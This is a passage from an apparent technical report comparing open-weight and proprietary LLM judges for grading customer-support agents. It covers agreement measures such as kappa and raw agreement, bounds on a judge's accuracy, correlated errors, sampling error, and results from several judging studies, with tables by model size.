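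These measures usually have the same maximum, 1, so it is easy to mistakenly compare values from different measures. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) uses correlation for scores and kappa for choices between two responses. Its four strongest decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, got correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 and kappas of 0.19 to 0.39. The best judge in the study, Gemini 3.8 Flash, has an "overall agreement" of 0.60, which doesn't mean it matched 60% of the reference verdicts.

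### Ties and unreadable verdicts

A pairwise judge can usually declare a tie, and how ties are treated can change measured agreement by twenty points or more. In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 experiments, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of 1,343 votes when ties counted as a third verdict. Agreement rose to 85% on the 859 votes that remained after excluding those where either side declared a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. The same exclusions raised agreement between two versions of GPT-4, one comparing answers and the other scoring them singly, from 70% to 97%.

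Part of the rise comes from chance, since random verdicts match a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. The rest comes from dropping the close calls, which are the hardest to judge. A company that compares two versions of the same agent will see many close calls, so the lower figure is the better guide. Norman and colleagues exclude human ties from raw agreement but apparently not from kappa, which probably explains some of the gap between the two.

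Verdicts that the software can't read raise a similar problem. The one-billion-parameter Llama judge that Laddha and colleagues tested gave no readable verdict 6% of the time. Suppose such a judge agrees with a closed judge on 80% of the items where its verdict is readable. Agreement is 80% if the company drops the unreadable items and 75.2% if it counts them as disagreements. If it records them as fail verdicts, and the closed judge failed a tenth of those items, agreement is 75.8%.

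Rao and Callison-Burch drop unusable verdicts, while Xu and colleagues count them as fails. The choice made almost no difference for Xu and colleagues, because only 47 of about 120,000 gpt-oss-120b verdicts were unreadable, but it matters more for small judges. If long or confusing conversations cause most of the unreadable replies, dropping those replies removes some of the hardest items and inflates the judge's measured agreement. When choosing between judges, counting unreadable replies as disagreements seems fairest, since in daily use the company would have no verdict on those items.

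### What agreement implies about accuracy

None of these measures shows how often the local judge is right, because the reference judge also makes mistakes. If the company knows how often the reference judge is right, it can still work out a range for the local judge's accuracy on pass-or-fail verdicts.

Let a be the share of items the reference gets right, g the raw agreement, and b the share on which the reference is right and the local judge agrees with it. The local judge is right in two situations. One is when it agrees with a correct reference, which has share b. The other is when it disagrees with a wrong reference, because with only two possible verdicts the opposite of a wrong one must be right. The reference is wrong on 1 − a of the items, and the local judge agrees with it on g − b of them, so this second share is (1 − a) − (g − b). Adding the two gives

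accuracy of the local judge = 1 − a − g + 2b

The company doesn't know b, but b can't be larger than either a or g. It also can't be smaller than a + g − 1, since the two shares would otherwise not fit into the same set of items. As long as a + g is at least 1, the accuracy therefore lies between

a + g − 1 and 1 − |a − g|

If a reference is right on 85% of 1,000 items and a local judge agrees with it on 80%, the local judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. The two disagree on 200 items. In the worst case, the reference is right on all 200, so the local judge is right on 650 of the 1,000 items. In the best case, the local judge is right on all 150 items the reference got wrong and wrong on the other 50 disagreements, so it is right on 950.

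The width of the range is twice the reference's error rate or twice the disagreement rate, whichever is smaller. If the reference is right on 96% of items and the local judge agrees with it on 80%, the local judge's accuracy is between 76% and 84%. Agreement with a more accurate reference is therefore much more informative. These bounds don't apply to scores or to verdicts that allow ties, because two judges can then disagree and both be wrong.

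### Why shared errors inflate agreement

The local judge's position in that range depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the reference. If two judges are each right on 85% of items and their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 72.25% of items and both wrong on 2.25%, so they agree on 74.5%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on 100% of items, though each is still right on only 85%.

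Assuming that the local judge's mistakes are unrelated to the reference's would overstate the local judge's accuracy. Under that assumption, 80% agreement with a reference that is right on 85% of items implies that the local judge is right on about 93%. But 80% agreement is also consistent with a local judge that is right on only 85%, if both are wrong on 5% of items instead of the 2.25% expected from unrelated mistakes.

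Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As open-weight judges improve, their agreement with closed judges may therefore rise partly because they share more mistakes.

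Rao and Callison-Burch found the same tendency in judging when they compared language-model judges with Jev, a commercial decision model. When human labels contradicted Jev's most confident verdicts, the language models gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been unrelated. On HelpSteer2, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges but 0.31 between judges and human labels.

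Some of this may not be error. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that judges could also agree with each other more than with the human labels because the labels are noisy or because the judges all tend to score lower than people do. On six of their seven sets of graded items, Jev and all three language models scored lower on average than the human raters, who may have followed conventions that the written instructions left out. Kim and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, since their questions had an answer key.

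A company can reduce the problem by choosing a reference judge from a different developer than its local judge. For example, gpt-oss-120b's agreement with another OpenAI model is probably weaker evidence than its agreement with a Gemini or Claude model. Adding a second closed judge from another company helps a little, but both closed judges may share the local judge's mistakes, and the company can only check for this using items with known answers.

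### Sampling error

An agreement figure also depends on which items happened to be in the test. For n independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(g(1 − g) / n)

The benchmark that Laskar and colleagues used for judging contains 313 conversations after filtering. At 80% agreement, 313 items give a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 84%. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 680 items. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many.

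Several verdicts on the same conversation add less information than the formula assumes. If three agents each respond to the 313 conversations, there are 939 verdicts, and the formula gives a margin of 2.6 points. But a confusing conversation is likely to be hard to judge all three times, so the real margin is probably between 2.6 and 4.4 points. Rao and Callison-Burch account for this by resampling whole essays or dialogues, with all their verdicts, 10,000 times and measuring how much the results vary.

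Kappa is less precise than raw agreement, because dividing by 1 − p_e magnifies the error. In the example of two judges that agree on 940 of 1,000 conversations, the margin of error on raw agreement is about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.18 gives a margin of roughly 0.08 on the kappa of 0.67. With 313 conversations, the margin on kappa would be about 0.15.

When two local judges grade the same items, comparing their separate margins of error is needlessly cautious. Suppose one agrees with the closed judge on 80% of 313 items and the other on 85%, so that their margins overlap. Only the items where exactly one of them matches the closed judge help show which is closer to it. If there are 30 such items and the second judge matches on 23, the difference is unlikely to be luck, but if there are 100 and it matches on 58, luck could easily explain the difference. McNemar's test makes this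 calculation, and Laskar and colleagues used it to check that their judges really did become more lenient without a reference answer.

Sampling error also widens the accuracy range. If the reference is right on exactly 85% of items and the two judges agree on 80% of 313 items, the local judge's accuracy could be anywhere from about 61% to 99%. More unlabelled items would narrow that range towards 65% to 95%, but no further.

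## Direct comparisons with proprietary judges

Researchers have had open-weight and closed judges grade the same phone agents, legal summaries, chart captions and several other kinds of output. The largest open-weight judges tend to agree with closed judges about as often as closed judges agree with each other. Judges of around 8B do worse, and the 80% agreement that Dialpad reported for them is weaker evidence of a close match than it seems.

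### Tool calls at Dialpad

Laskar and colleagues took their conversations from Confetti, a public benchmark in which users talk to assistants that have tools. They kept the 313 items whose correct answer is a tool call. Three speech systems, with two voices each, read out each user's request, producing six spoken versions. Three voice agents then responded to each version, giving about 5,600 responses in total: OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-Omni. The judges read everything as text and graded each response 1 or 0.

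Without a reference answer, the two closed judges passed most of the responses:

| Agent | Pass rate from GPT-5 | Pass rate from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 81.1% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Average | 80.3% | 83.3% |

The closed judges' scores nearly matched on two of the agents but were eight points apart on Google's. Laskar and colleagues suspect that Gemini favours a model from its own family. The gap shrank to about three points when both judges could see the correct call, which fits that explanation. But GPT-5 may simply be stricter about something this agent does often, such as asking for travel dates before it searches for a hotel.

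Two experts from the research team reviewed 200 cases where Gemini and GPT-5 disagreed to see whether either closed judge was more reliable. They preferred Gemini's verdict in 52% of cases and GPT-5's in 48%. The margin of error on 200 cases is about seven points, so either judge could be slightly better. When the two disagree, then, relying on either one is little better than picking a verdict at random, and a local judge that contradicts GPT-5 in such cases may well be right.

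Disagreement between closed judges also limits how closely a local judge can match them. When the two disagree on a response, a local judge's pass-or-fail verdict matches exactly one of them. The pass rates for Google's agent show that the closed judges agreed on at most 92% of its responses, so a local judge could average at most 96% agreement with the two on those responses.

Laskar and colleagues then gave the same job to Qwen3 models of several sizes. Judges with at least 8B parameters agreed with the closed judges about 80% of the time, and the 32B judge agreed more than 85% of the time. They conclude that open judges are viable for organisations that can't send customer data to a closed judge's API. They don't say in the text which agents' responses these percentages cover, or whether the judges saw the reference answers. They also ran their models at a temperature of 0.6 wherever the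 setting was available, so some of the disagreement is probably random.

### What 80% agreement is worth

If the percentages cover all three agents equally and the judges had no reference answers, a program that passed every response would agree with GPT-5 on 80.3% of them and with Gemini on 83.3%. Its raw agreement would be at least as high as the 8B judge's and only a few points below the 32B judge's.

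Estimating kappa also requires assuming that the local judge passes 81.8% of responses, the average for the closed judges. Chance agreement is then 0.818² + 0.182² = 70.2%, which gives a kappa of 0.33 for 80% agreement and 0.50 for 85%. The estimate depends heavily on the local judge's pass rate. At 80% agreement, kappa would be 0.19 if the local judge passed 90% of responses and 0.46 if it passed 70%. If the closed judges did have the reference answers, they passed fewer responses, about 76%, and the kappas for 80% and 85% agreement rise to roughly 0.45 and 0.59.

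The support company would probably care more about how many bad calls the local judge finds. The average closed judge fails 182 of 1,000 responses. If a local judge also fails 182, the two judges have 82 failed responses in common at 80% agreement and 107 at 85%. The 8B judge would therefore find about 45% of the responses that a closed judge fails, and the 32B judge about 59%. Even the 8B judge would still be useful for choosing which calls a supervisor reviews, since 45% of the calls it flagged would be ones that a closed judge had failed, compared with 18% of calls picked at random.

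The prompt also leaves out the values that the agent fills in. Laskar and colleagues examined cases where an agent made the right call from text but failed when it heard the same request as audio. Wrong values, such as a misheard city, caused 57% of these failures for Google's agent, 54% for OpenAI's and 40% for Qwen3-Omni. Two judges that follow the prompt literally would pass every response with a wrong value and agree perfectly. The agents scored between 59% and 70% when graded automatically against the benchmark's answers, values included, while the closed judges' average pass rates were between 77% and 85%. Some of that difference comes from overly strict labels, like the one for the question about Jamaica's capital, but some of it surely comes from incorrect calls that both judges passed.

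Adding the values to the prompt would make the comparison more informative because the closed judges would fail more responses. A program that passed everything would then agree with them less often, so high agreement would be harder to get by luck.

One of the three agents, Qwen3-Omni, comes from the same family as the local judges. If Qwen judges favour Qwen agents, raw agreement might barely show it, because the closed judges passed nearly 84% of that agent's responses. A company that uses a Qwen judge to compare a Qwen agent with others should check each agent's pass rate against the rate given by a second judge from another developer.

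### A larger study of tool calls

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues at ServiceNow (2026) compared open-weight and closed judges on harder tool-calling problems. They generated 3,808 artificial requests, each with 8 to 19 tools and a verified sequence of correct calls, and wrote each request at three levels of difficulty. Five models attempted the requests. Six judges then scored every attempt 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four questions: whether it used the right tools, supplied the right arguments, ordered the calls correctly and covered the whole request.

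The table gives exact agreement when the judges could see the correct calls, with kappa in brackets.

| Judge | With Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With Gemini 2.5 Pro | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.4% (0.23) | 74.5% (0.39) | 75.2% (0.42) |
| QwQ-32B | 85.1% (0.49) | 80.7% (0.41) | 79.7% (0.45) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.2% (0.42) | 81.6% (0.44) | 79.8% (0.45) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 76.5% (0.33) | 78.4% (0.43) |
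| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% (0.33) | – | 76.4% (0.43) |

The three proprietary judges agreed with each other on 76% to 78% of scores. Alibaba's QwQ-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b both agreed with every proprietary judge more often than the proprietary judges agreed with each other. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5.4 would therefore have changed more scores than replacing it with either of these open-weight models. The smaller gpt-oss-20b agreed with each proprietary judge less often than these two models did.

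Part of the reason may be that the closed judges were too rigid about the order of calls. Verma and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini marked down sequences that did the same job as the reference calls in a different order. Between 94% and 97% of the disagreements between judges involved the half mark, so the judges rarely contradicted each other outright. A company that only needs a pass or a fail might see higher agreement.

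Without the correct calls, average agreement across the six judges rose from 79% to 93%, even though the task was harder. Verma and colleagues attribute this to their prompt, which told the judges to give full marks by default. Chance agreement, calculated from their averages, rose from about 64% to 83%. But average kappa also rose, from 0.42 to 0.56, so the default probably doesn't explain the whole rise in agreement.

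Size mattered more when the prompt left out the correct calls. Kappa then tended to fall as the difference in size between two judges grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83, compared with only −0.17 when the prompt included the correct calls. This is bad news for the support company, which would like to use a small judge but has no reference answers. However, the result rests on 15 pairs of judges, and the ranking by size must be partly guesswork because the makers of the closed judges don't publish their sizes.

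Verma and colleagues also tried Prometheus-2, an open-weight model trained specifically to judge text. It agreed with the closed judges on only 43% to 47% of scores, with all kappas below 0.07. Training on essays and chat replies evidently didn't prepare it to score tool calls.

### Checklists for expert documents

Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check extracts from long professional documents against a reference answer, one checklist item at a time. To see whether GPT-4o was necessary for this step, they repeated it with six open-weight models and measured how well the resulting scores correlated with GPT-4o's. The average covers ten tasks, four of which appear separately here:

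| Judge | Average | Facts from court transcripts | Legal case summaries | Medical diagnoses | Molecule descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
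| Mistral-Large 123B | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The larger model had the higher average in each of the three families, by 0.16 for Llama (8B to 70B), 0.10 for Qwen (7B to 72B), and only 0.03 for Mistral (12B to 123B). The choice of family mattered just as much as size. Qwen2.5-7B beat the 8B Llama by 0.13 and came close to the 70B Llama. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller closed model from GPT-4o's family, averaged 0.82, so it tracked GPT-4o less closely than Qwen2.5-72B did.

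The task made a bigger difference than either. All the judges except the 8B Llama were nearly interchangeable with GPT-4o on molecule descriptions, but the small judges' scores bore little relation to GPT-4o's on statements of fact from court transcripts. Ruan and colleagues found that judges matched GPT-4o better on tasks where the tested models scored higher, and they recommend larger judges for hard tasks.

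A task that is hard for the tested models isn't necessarily hard to judge, however. The models scored about 10% at best on describing proteins, yet five of the six open-weight judges had correlations of at least 0.98 on that task. A wrong protein name is easy to spot. Deciding whether two long accounts of a trial contain the same facts takes more judgement, which may be why the court task separated the judges so clearly. A company can use this difference to guess how large a judge it needs. Checking a booking date is closer to the protein task, while deciding whether an agent explained a refund policy properly is closer to the court task.

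Ruan and colleagues treated GPT-4o's scores as ground truth, with some justification: GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed on individual items with kappas of 0.81 to 0.89 on four tasks. But they also tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge of the extraction step and dropped it because it marked nearly everything correct, so an open-weight replacement that closely matched its scores would have been a poor judge of that step too.

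These correlations probably overstate how well small judges would perform for the support company, because every judge had a reference answer and only had to compare short extracts.

### Small vision models and charts

*Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same first author as the Dialpad paper, tested 13 open-weight models of 2B to 9B that can read images as well as text. Each judge saw a chart with either two answers to a question about it or two captions for it, and had to pick the better one or declare a tie. GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B, an open-weight judge, supplied the reference verdicts. The judges had to reply in JSON, a structured text format, and the team counted a reply as wrong if their software couldn't read it.

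The agreement figures below are averages over the study's three sets of charts.

| Judge | Size | Agreement with GPT-4o | Replies in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 2B | 28% | 79% |
| PaliGemma | 3B | 0% | 0% |
| XGen-MM | 3.8B | 70% | 98% |
| Janus-Pro | 7B | 49% | 97% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7B | 67% | 99% |
| LLaVA-Critic | 7B | 76% | 100% |
| Idefics | 9B | 22% | 35% |

Size explains very little here. XGen-MM, with 3.8B parameters, beat most of the 7B models, and the largest model in the study came close to the bottom. Idefics failed mainly because its replies were unreadable. Dividing its agreement by its share of readable replies gives about 63%, not far below Qwen2-VL 7B. PaliGemma had no training in following instructions. A company could fix some of these failures by having its serving software force the reply into the right format, but that wouldn't help Janus-Pro, whose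 replies were nearly all readable.

Agreement also depended on the reference judge. On one set of charts, LLaVA-Critic-7B agreed with GPT-4o 75% of the time and with the 70B model from its own family 84% of the time. The shared family may explain some of the gap, but XGen-MM, from another developer, was also eight points closer to the 70B judge. When two members of the team rated 100 responses, their scores were slightly closer to the 70B judge's than to GPT-4o's.

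LLaVA-Critic-7B had the highest average agreement with GPT-4o of all 13 models, partly because its developers had trained it to judge. Other results from the same study are a good reason not to choose a judge on average agreement alone. For each of 400 charts, the team wrote a detailed instruction, one response that followed it and another with similar content that ignored it. LLaVA-Critic-7B identified the response that followed the instruction only 45.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Alibaba's mPLUG-Owl3-7B did so 93.5% of the time, although it had agreed with GPT-4o on only about 60% of the chart comparisons. LLaVA-Critic-7B also had the strongest preference for longer answers.

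### Large open-weight judges and newer closed ones

Xu and colleagues' comparison of gpt-oss-120b with two closed judges of chatbot replies breaks down by pair as follows:

| Pair of judges | Raw agreement | Kappa | Rank correlation over 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| gpt-oss-120b and Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 0.64 | 0.98 |

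Because about 90% of items pass, agreement on failures is more informative than raw agreement. If both judges in a pair fail the same number of items, these figures imply that gpt-oss-120b also fails around 60% of the items that a closed judge fails, compared with about 67% between the two closed judges. The gap is real but small, and it barely affects the ranking of the 14 models.

The open-weight judge, gpt-oss-120b, was also about as strict overall as the closed judges. It passed 64% of whole tasks, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5 and 68% for Claude. Switching to it from either closed judge would have changed a company's pass rate less than switching from Claude to GPT-5.5.

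gpt-oss-120b was also one of the 14 models being scored, so Xu and colleagues could check whether it favoured its own replies. It scored them 2.8 points higher than the closed judges did on average. The gap was even larger for two weak models from another developer, Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3 32B, while it scored the strongest models about three points lower than the closed judges did. Xu and colleagues conclude that it pulls scores towards the middle and doesn't clearly favour its own replies. A company that uses it to compare a good agent with a bad one can therefore expect it to slightly understate the difference.

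*ContextAdapt* (2026), which tests how well models adapt their answers to a situation, makes a similar comparison with newer closed judges. Its open-weight judge is Command A, a 111B model from Cohere. On whether an answer reached the correct outcome, Command A agreed with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 95.3% of answers (kappa 0.58) and with GPT-5.6 Luna on 90.7% (kappa 0.40). The two closed judges agreed with each other on 90.8% (kappa 0.45). GPT-5.6 Luna therefore agreed less with each of the other judges than they did with each other, and an engineer who compared Command A only with GPT-5.6 Luna might have blamed Command A for the disagreements.

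The same judges also classified the kind of reason each answer gave, and Command A did fall behind on this task. It agreed with the two closed judges on 56% and 59% of answers, while they agreed with each other on 69%. Classifying reasons requires finer distinctions than deciding whether an outcome is correct, as judging court transcripts did in Ruan and colleagues' comparison.

Size doesn't guarantee agreement either. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tests whether a chatbot's advice neglects the user's goal. It compares GPT-4.1 and the open-weight Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, as judges on 1,610 items. GPT-4.1 flagged 30.9% of the items and Kimi K2 flagged 20.4%. The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.59 and argues that the uneven verdicts lowered it artificially.

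That defence is only partly convincing, because the difference in flag rates is itself a disagreement. Even if GPT-4.1 had flagged everything that Kimi did, Kimi would have missed a third of GPT-4.1's flags. The two flag rates and the paper's balanced accuracy of 0.75, with GPT-4.1 as the standard, imply that Kimi actually missed about 45% of them and passed about 95% of the items that GPT-4.1 passed. Kimi seems to have applied a higher threshold for what counts as a problem. A clearer prompt with examples of borderline advice might close much of the gap. These figures don't show whether GPT-4.1's threshold was the better one.

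Newer closed judges also differ a good deal in the scores they give. *MA-Bench* (2026) scores plans written by models. GPT-6 Astra's average score was 0.53 with GPT-5.6 as the judge, 0.60 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.64 with Claude Opus 5. But all three judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory designs for copying DNA, used Claude Mythos 5.1 to check its existing grades. Mythos's grades matched the existing ones on 99% of attempts at tasks with experimental records to compare against, but on only 84% of attempts at tasks without them. Mythos also refused to grade 63 of 450 attempts because of its safety rules. A proprietary judge could similarly refuse to grade a company's transcripts if they touch on medicines or chemicals, leaving no proprietary verdicts on those transcripts to compare with a local judge's.

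Two further comparisons suggest that the best judges resemble each other regardless of who develops them. In *GPBam*, the benchmark of German law exams, Claude Opus 5 ranked 21 essays in much the same order as a panel of three mid-sized open-weight judges. The judges differed in how harshly they marked, and there are no human grades to show which were right. *OSReward* (2026) compared 27 judges of agents that operate a computer. Top judges from different developers had kappas of about 0.71 with each other. Over all 27 judges, average kappa was only slightly higher within a family (0.73) than across families (0.71). *OSReward* also attributes most of the performance gap between open-weight and closed judges to the smaller open-weight models.

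### Agreement by size

The table lists the main results by model size. Percentages are raw agreement, r is a correlation, and κ is kappa. Where a study used several closed judges, the figure is an average unless the table gives a range. Kappas marked "est." are the estimates worked out above for the Dialpad study.

| Open-weight judge | Task | Reference judge | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
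| Qwen2-VL 2B | Comparing chart answers | GPT-4o | 28% | Laskar and colleagues |
| XGen-MM 3.8B | Comparing chart answers | GPT-4o | 70% | Laskar and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Comparing chart answers | GPT-4o | 67% | Laskar and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Expert checklists | GPT-4o | r 0.78 | Ruan and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Expert checklists | GPT-4o | r 0.65 | Ruan and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B | Choice of tool | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 80%, κ 0.33 est. | Laskar and colleagues |
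| Mistral-Nemo 12B | Expert checklists | GPT-4o | r 0.80 | Ruan and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | Sequences of tool calls | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 73%, κ 0.34 | Verma and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B | Sequences of tool calls | the same three | 82%, κ 0.45 | Verma and colleagues |
| Qwen3 32B | Choice of tool | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | over 85%, κ 0.50 est. | Laskar and colleagues |
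| Llama 3.3 70B | Expert checklists | GPT-4o | r 0.81 | Ruan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Expert checklists | GPT-4o | r 0.88 | Ruan and colleagues |
| Command A 111B | Correct outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 91–95%, κ 0.40–0.58 | *ContextAdapt* |
| gpt-oss-120b | Sequences of tool calls | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 82%, κ 0.44 | Verma and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | Chatbot instructions | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 93%, κ 0.53–0.57 | Xu and colleagues |
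| Mistral-Large 123B | Expert checklists | GPT-4o | r 0.83 | Ruan and colleagues |
| Kimi K2, about 1,000B | Quality of advice | GPT-4.1 | weighted κ 0.59 | *When Empathy Misses the Goal* |

The tasks and measures differ too much to fit a single trend across all of these results. For example, gpt-oss-120b reached 93% on chatbot instructions but 82% on tool calls. Comparisons within one study and one model family are safer, and in all of them the larger judge agreed more with the proprietary one on average.

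Those comparisons suggest that agreement rises steeply with model size at first and then much more slowly. Below about 4B, many judges fail because they can't reliably follow the instructions or the format, and a somewhat larger or better-trained model can agree far more. From about 8B upwards, the gains are modest. Qwen3 gained around five points between 8B and 32B, and gpt-oss gained about eight between 20B and 120B, or two to three points each time the size doubles. Somewhere between 30B and 120B, open models agree with closed judges roughly as well as closed judges agree with each other, and extra size can't be expected to add much after that. On easy comparisons, such as the molecule descriptions, a good 7B model already reaches that level.

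The choice of model can also matter more than a large difference in size. QwQ-32B matched gpt-oss-120b on tool calls with about a quarter of the total parameters, although gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only some of its parameters for each token. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of 8B, 14B and 32B, and found that the larger ones were not consistently better at keeping their verdicts when the prompt was reworded. On questions of relevance, the 32B judge was more sensitive to the wording than the 14B one.

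The small-model end of the curve is the most out of date. No study in the table compares a judge smaller than 20B with a closed model released in 2026, and the small judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025. Newer 8B and 9B models are better at most tasks and probably at judging too, so a company with one 24 GB card should test one before assuming it needs a 32B judge.

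## Tests against known answers and larger open models

When a local judge disagrees with a closed one, either could be wrong. Testing both on items with known answers shows how often each is right.

A company can also compare a small judge with a much larger open-weight one. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, but both models can run in-house, so a vendor whose contracts forbid sharing data with third parties can still compare them on real calls. The vendor could run gpt-oss-120b on one 80 GB GPU for a few days, then use a smaller model for everyday grading.

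### Small judges that see the correct answer

Laddha and colleagues tested sixteen open-weight judges, from 0.6B to 14B, on eight public question sets. Three sets cover mathematics, two cover school science, and three cover general reasoning, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Two models, a strong 32B Qwen and a weaker 8B Llama, answered all 32,412 questions, which gave each judge 64,824 answers to grade. A program determined whether each response was correct by extracting its final answer and comparing it with the official one.

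Laddha and colleagues also gave the judges the official answer and told them to compare it with the response's final answer, ignoring the reasoning. The judges therefore had to match answers more than solve problems. The study tested no closed judges, so its results don't show whether GPT-5 or Claude would have done better.

Most of the judges graded everything twice, once with a limit of ten tokens and once with 8,192. The Qwen3 family shows the effect of size most clearly:

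| Qwen3 judge | Accuracy with a one-word verdict | Accuracy with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| 1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| 8B | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| 14B | 89.5% | 87.9% |

With one-word verdicts, accuracy rises 16 points from 0.6B to 1.7B, another 3.5 from 1.7B to 4B, and only 2 more from 4B to 14B. With reasoning, it stops rising at 4B. The smallest judge's one-word verdicts are no more accurate than marking every response correct, which would score about 68%.

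Microsoft's 14B Phi-4 scored highest of the sixteen, at 89.6% with one-word verdicts. The 3.8B Phi-4-mini scored 88.2%, well ahead of the older Qwen2.5-7B at 77.5%.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 96% on the three mathematics sets but only 59% on the three general ones, where a judge that passed every answer would have scored 65%. Testing it on mathematics alone would therefore have badly overestimated its general accuracy. Laddha and colleagues suspect that its training concentrated on mathematics. The gap was only about ten points for Phi-4 and the two largest Qwen3 judges.

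Even that ten-point gap may overstate the weakness of the best judges. Much of it comes from HellaSwag, a set of questions about how everyday scenes continue. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense these questions require, but a judge that can see the correct letter doesn't need much of it. Phi-4, its two reasoning versions and the 8B and 14B Qwen3 judges all scored between 79.2% and 79.8% on HellaSwag, regardless of token limit. Such similar scores from different judges suggest that something in the test limits them. The program may have extracted the wrong letter from many responses, in which case every competent judge would disagree with it.

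HellaSwag accounts for 31% of the items and 61% of Phi-4's apparent errors. Without it, Phi-4's accuracy is 94%, and the one-word scores for the five Qwen3 judges become 73%, 87%, 92%, 93% and 94%. The scores still level off from about 4B, but at a higher level.

### Small judges that don't see the answer

The support company has no official answers to put in the prompt. *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested judges without official answers. GPT-4o-mini answered competition problems from MATH, a set Laddha and colleagues also used, and the team selected roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Each judge saw only the problem and one of these answers, and had to decide whether the answer was correct.

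These figures combine the results for algebra, number theory, and counting and probability:

| Qwen3 judge | Accuracy | Share of wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 54% | 6% |
| 1.7B | 58% | 14% |
| 4B | 70% | 43% |
| 8B | 62% | 24% |
| 14B | 69% | 41% |
| 32B | 84% | 68% |

In this test, the 4B, 8B and 14B judges scored between 62% and 70% and accepted most of the wrong answers. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 51%. In Laddha and colleagues' test, the same three judges all scored about 94% on MATH with one-word verdicts. The problems and responses weren't identical in the two studies, but a drop this large almost certainly comes mainly from hiding the correct answer from the judges.

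Size matters far more in this test, where the 32B judge beat the 14B one by 15 points, but it predicts performance less reliably. The 8B judge did worse than the 4B one, and it did no better when Bi and colleagues gave it three other roles in the prompt. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 71%, ahead of the older Llama 3 70B at 65%. A company choosing a judge for unlabelled work should therefore consider how recent a model is as well as how large.

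The errors are mostly bad calls that the judge passes, so the reported pass rate is much too high. The trend is still visible. If a judge catches 41% of bad calls and an agent's failure rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the failures the judge catches rise from about 2% of calls to 4%.

### When longer reasoning helps

Thirteen of Laddha and colleagues' judges could work under both token limits. Eight of the thirteen did better on mathematics with one-word verdicts, and eight did better on general reasoning when they reasoned first. Some differences were large. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 91% to 80% on MATH when it reasoned, while Qwen3 4B rose from 71% to 95% on the pronoun questions.

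In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse. They tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters on pairs of responses with known labels, with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and code, but on safety and factual knowledge it helped little and sometimes made the judges worse.

The two results are compatible, because only Laddha and colleagues showed their judges the official answer. Judging a mathematics answer then takes one comparison, and further reasoning mostly gives the judge a chance to abandon a correct verdict. Laddha and colleagues describe judges that followed a student's plausible working and accepted a wrong result. Without the official answer, the judge has to check the working, which is hard to do in one word. On a factual question, longer reasoning won't supply a fact that a small model hasn't learned.

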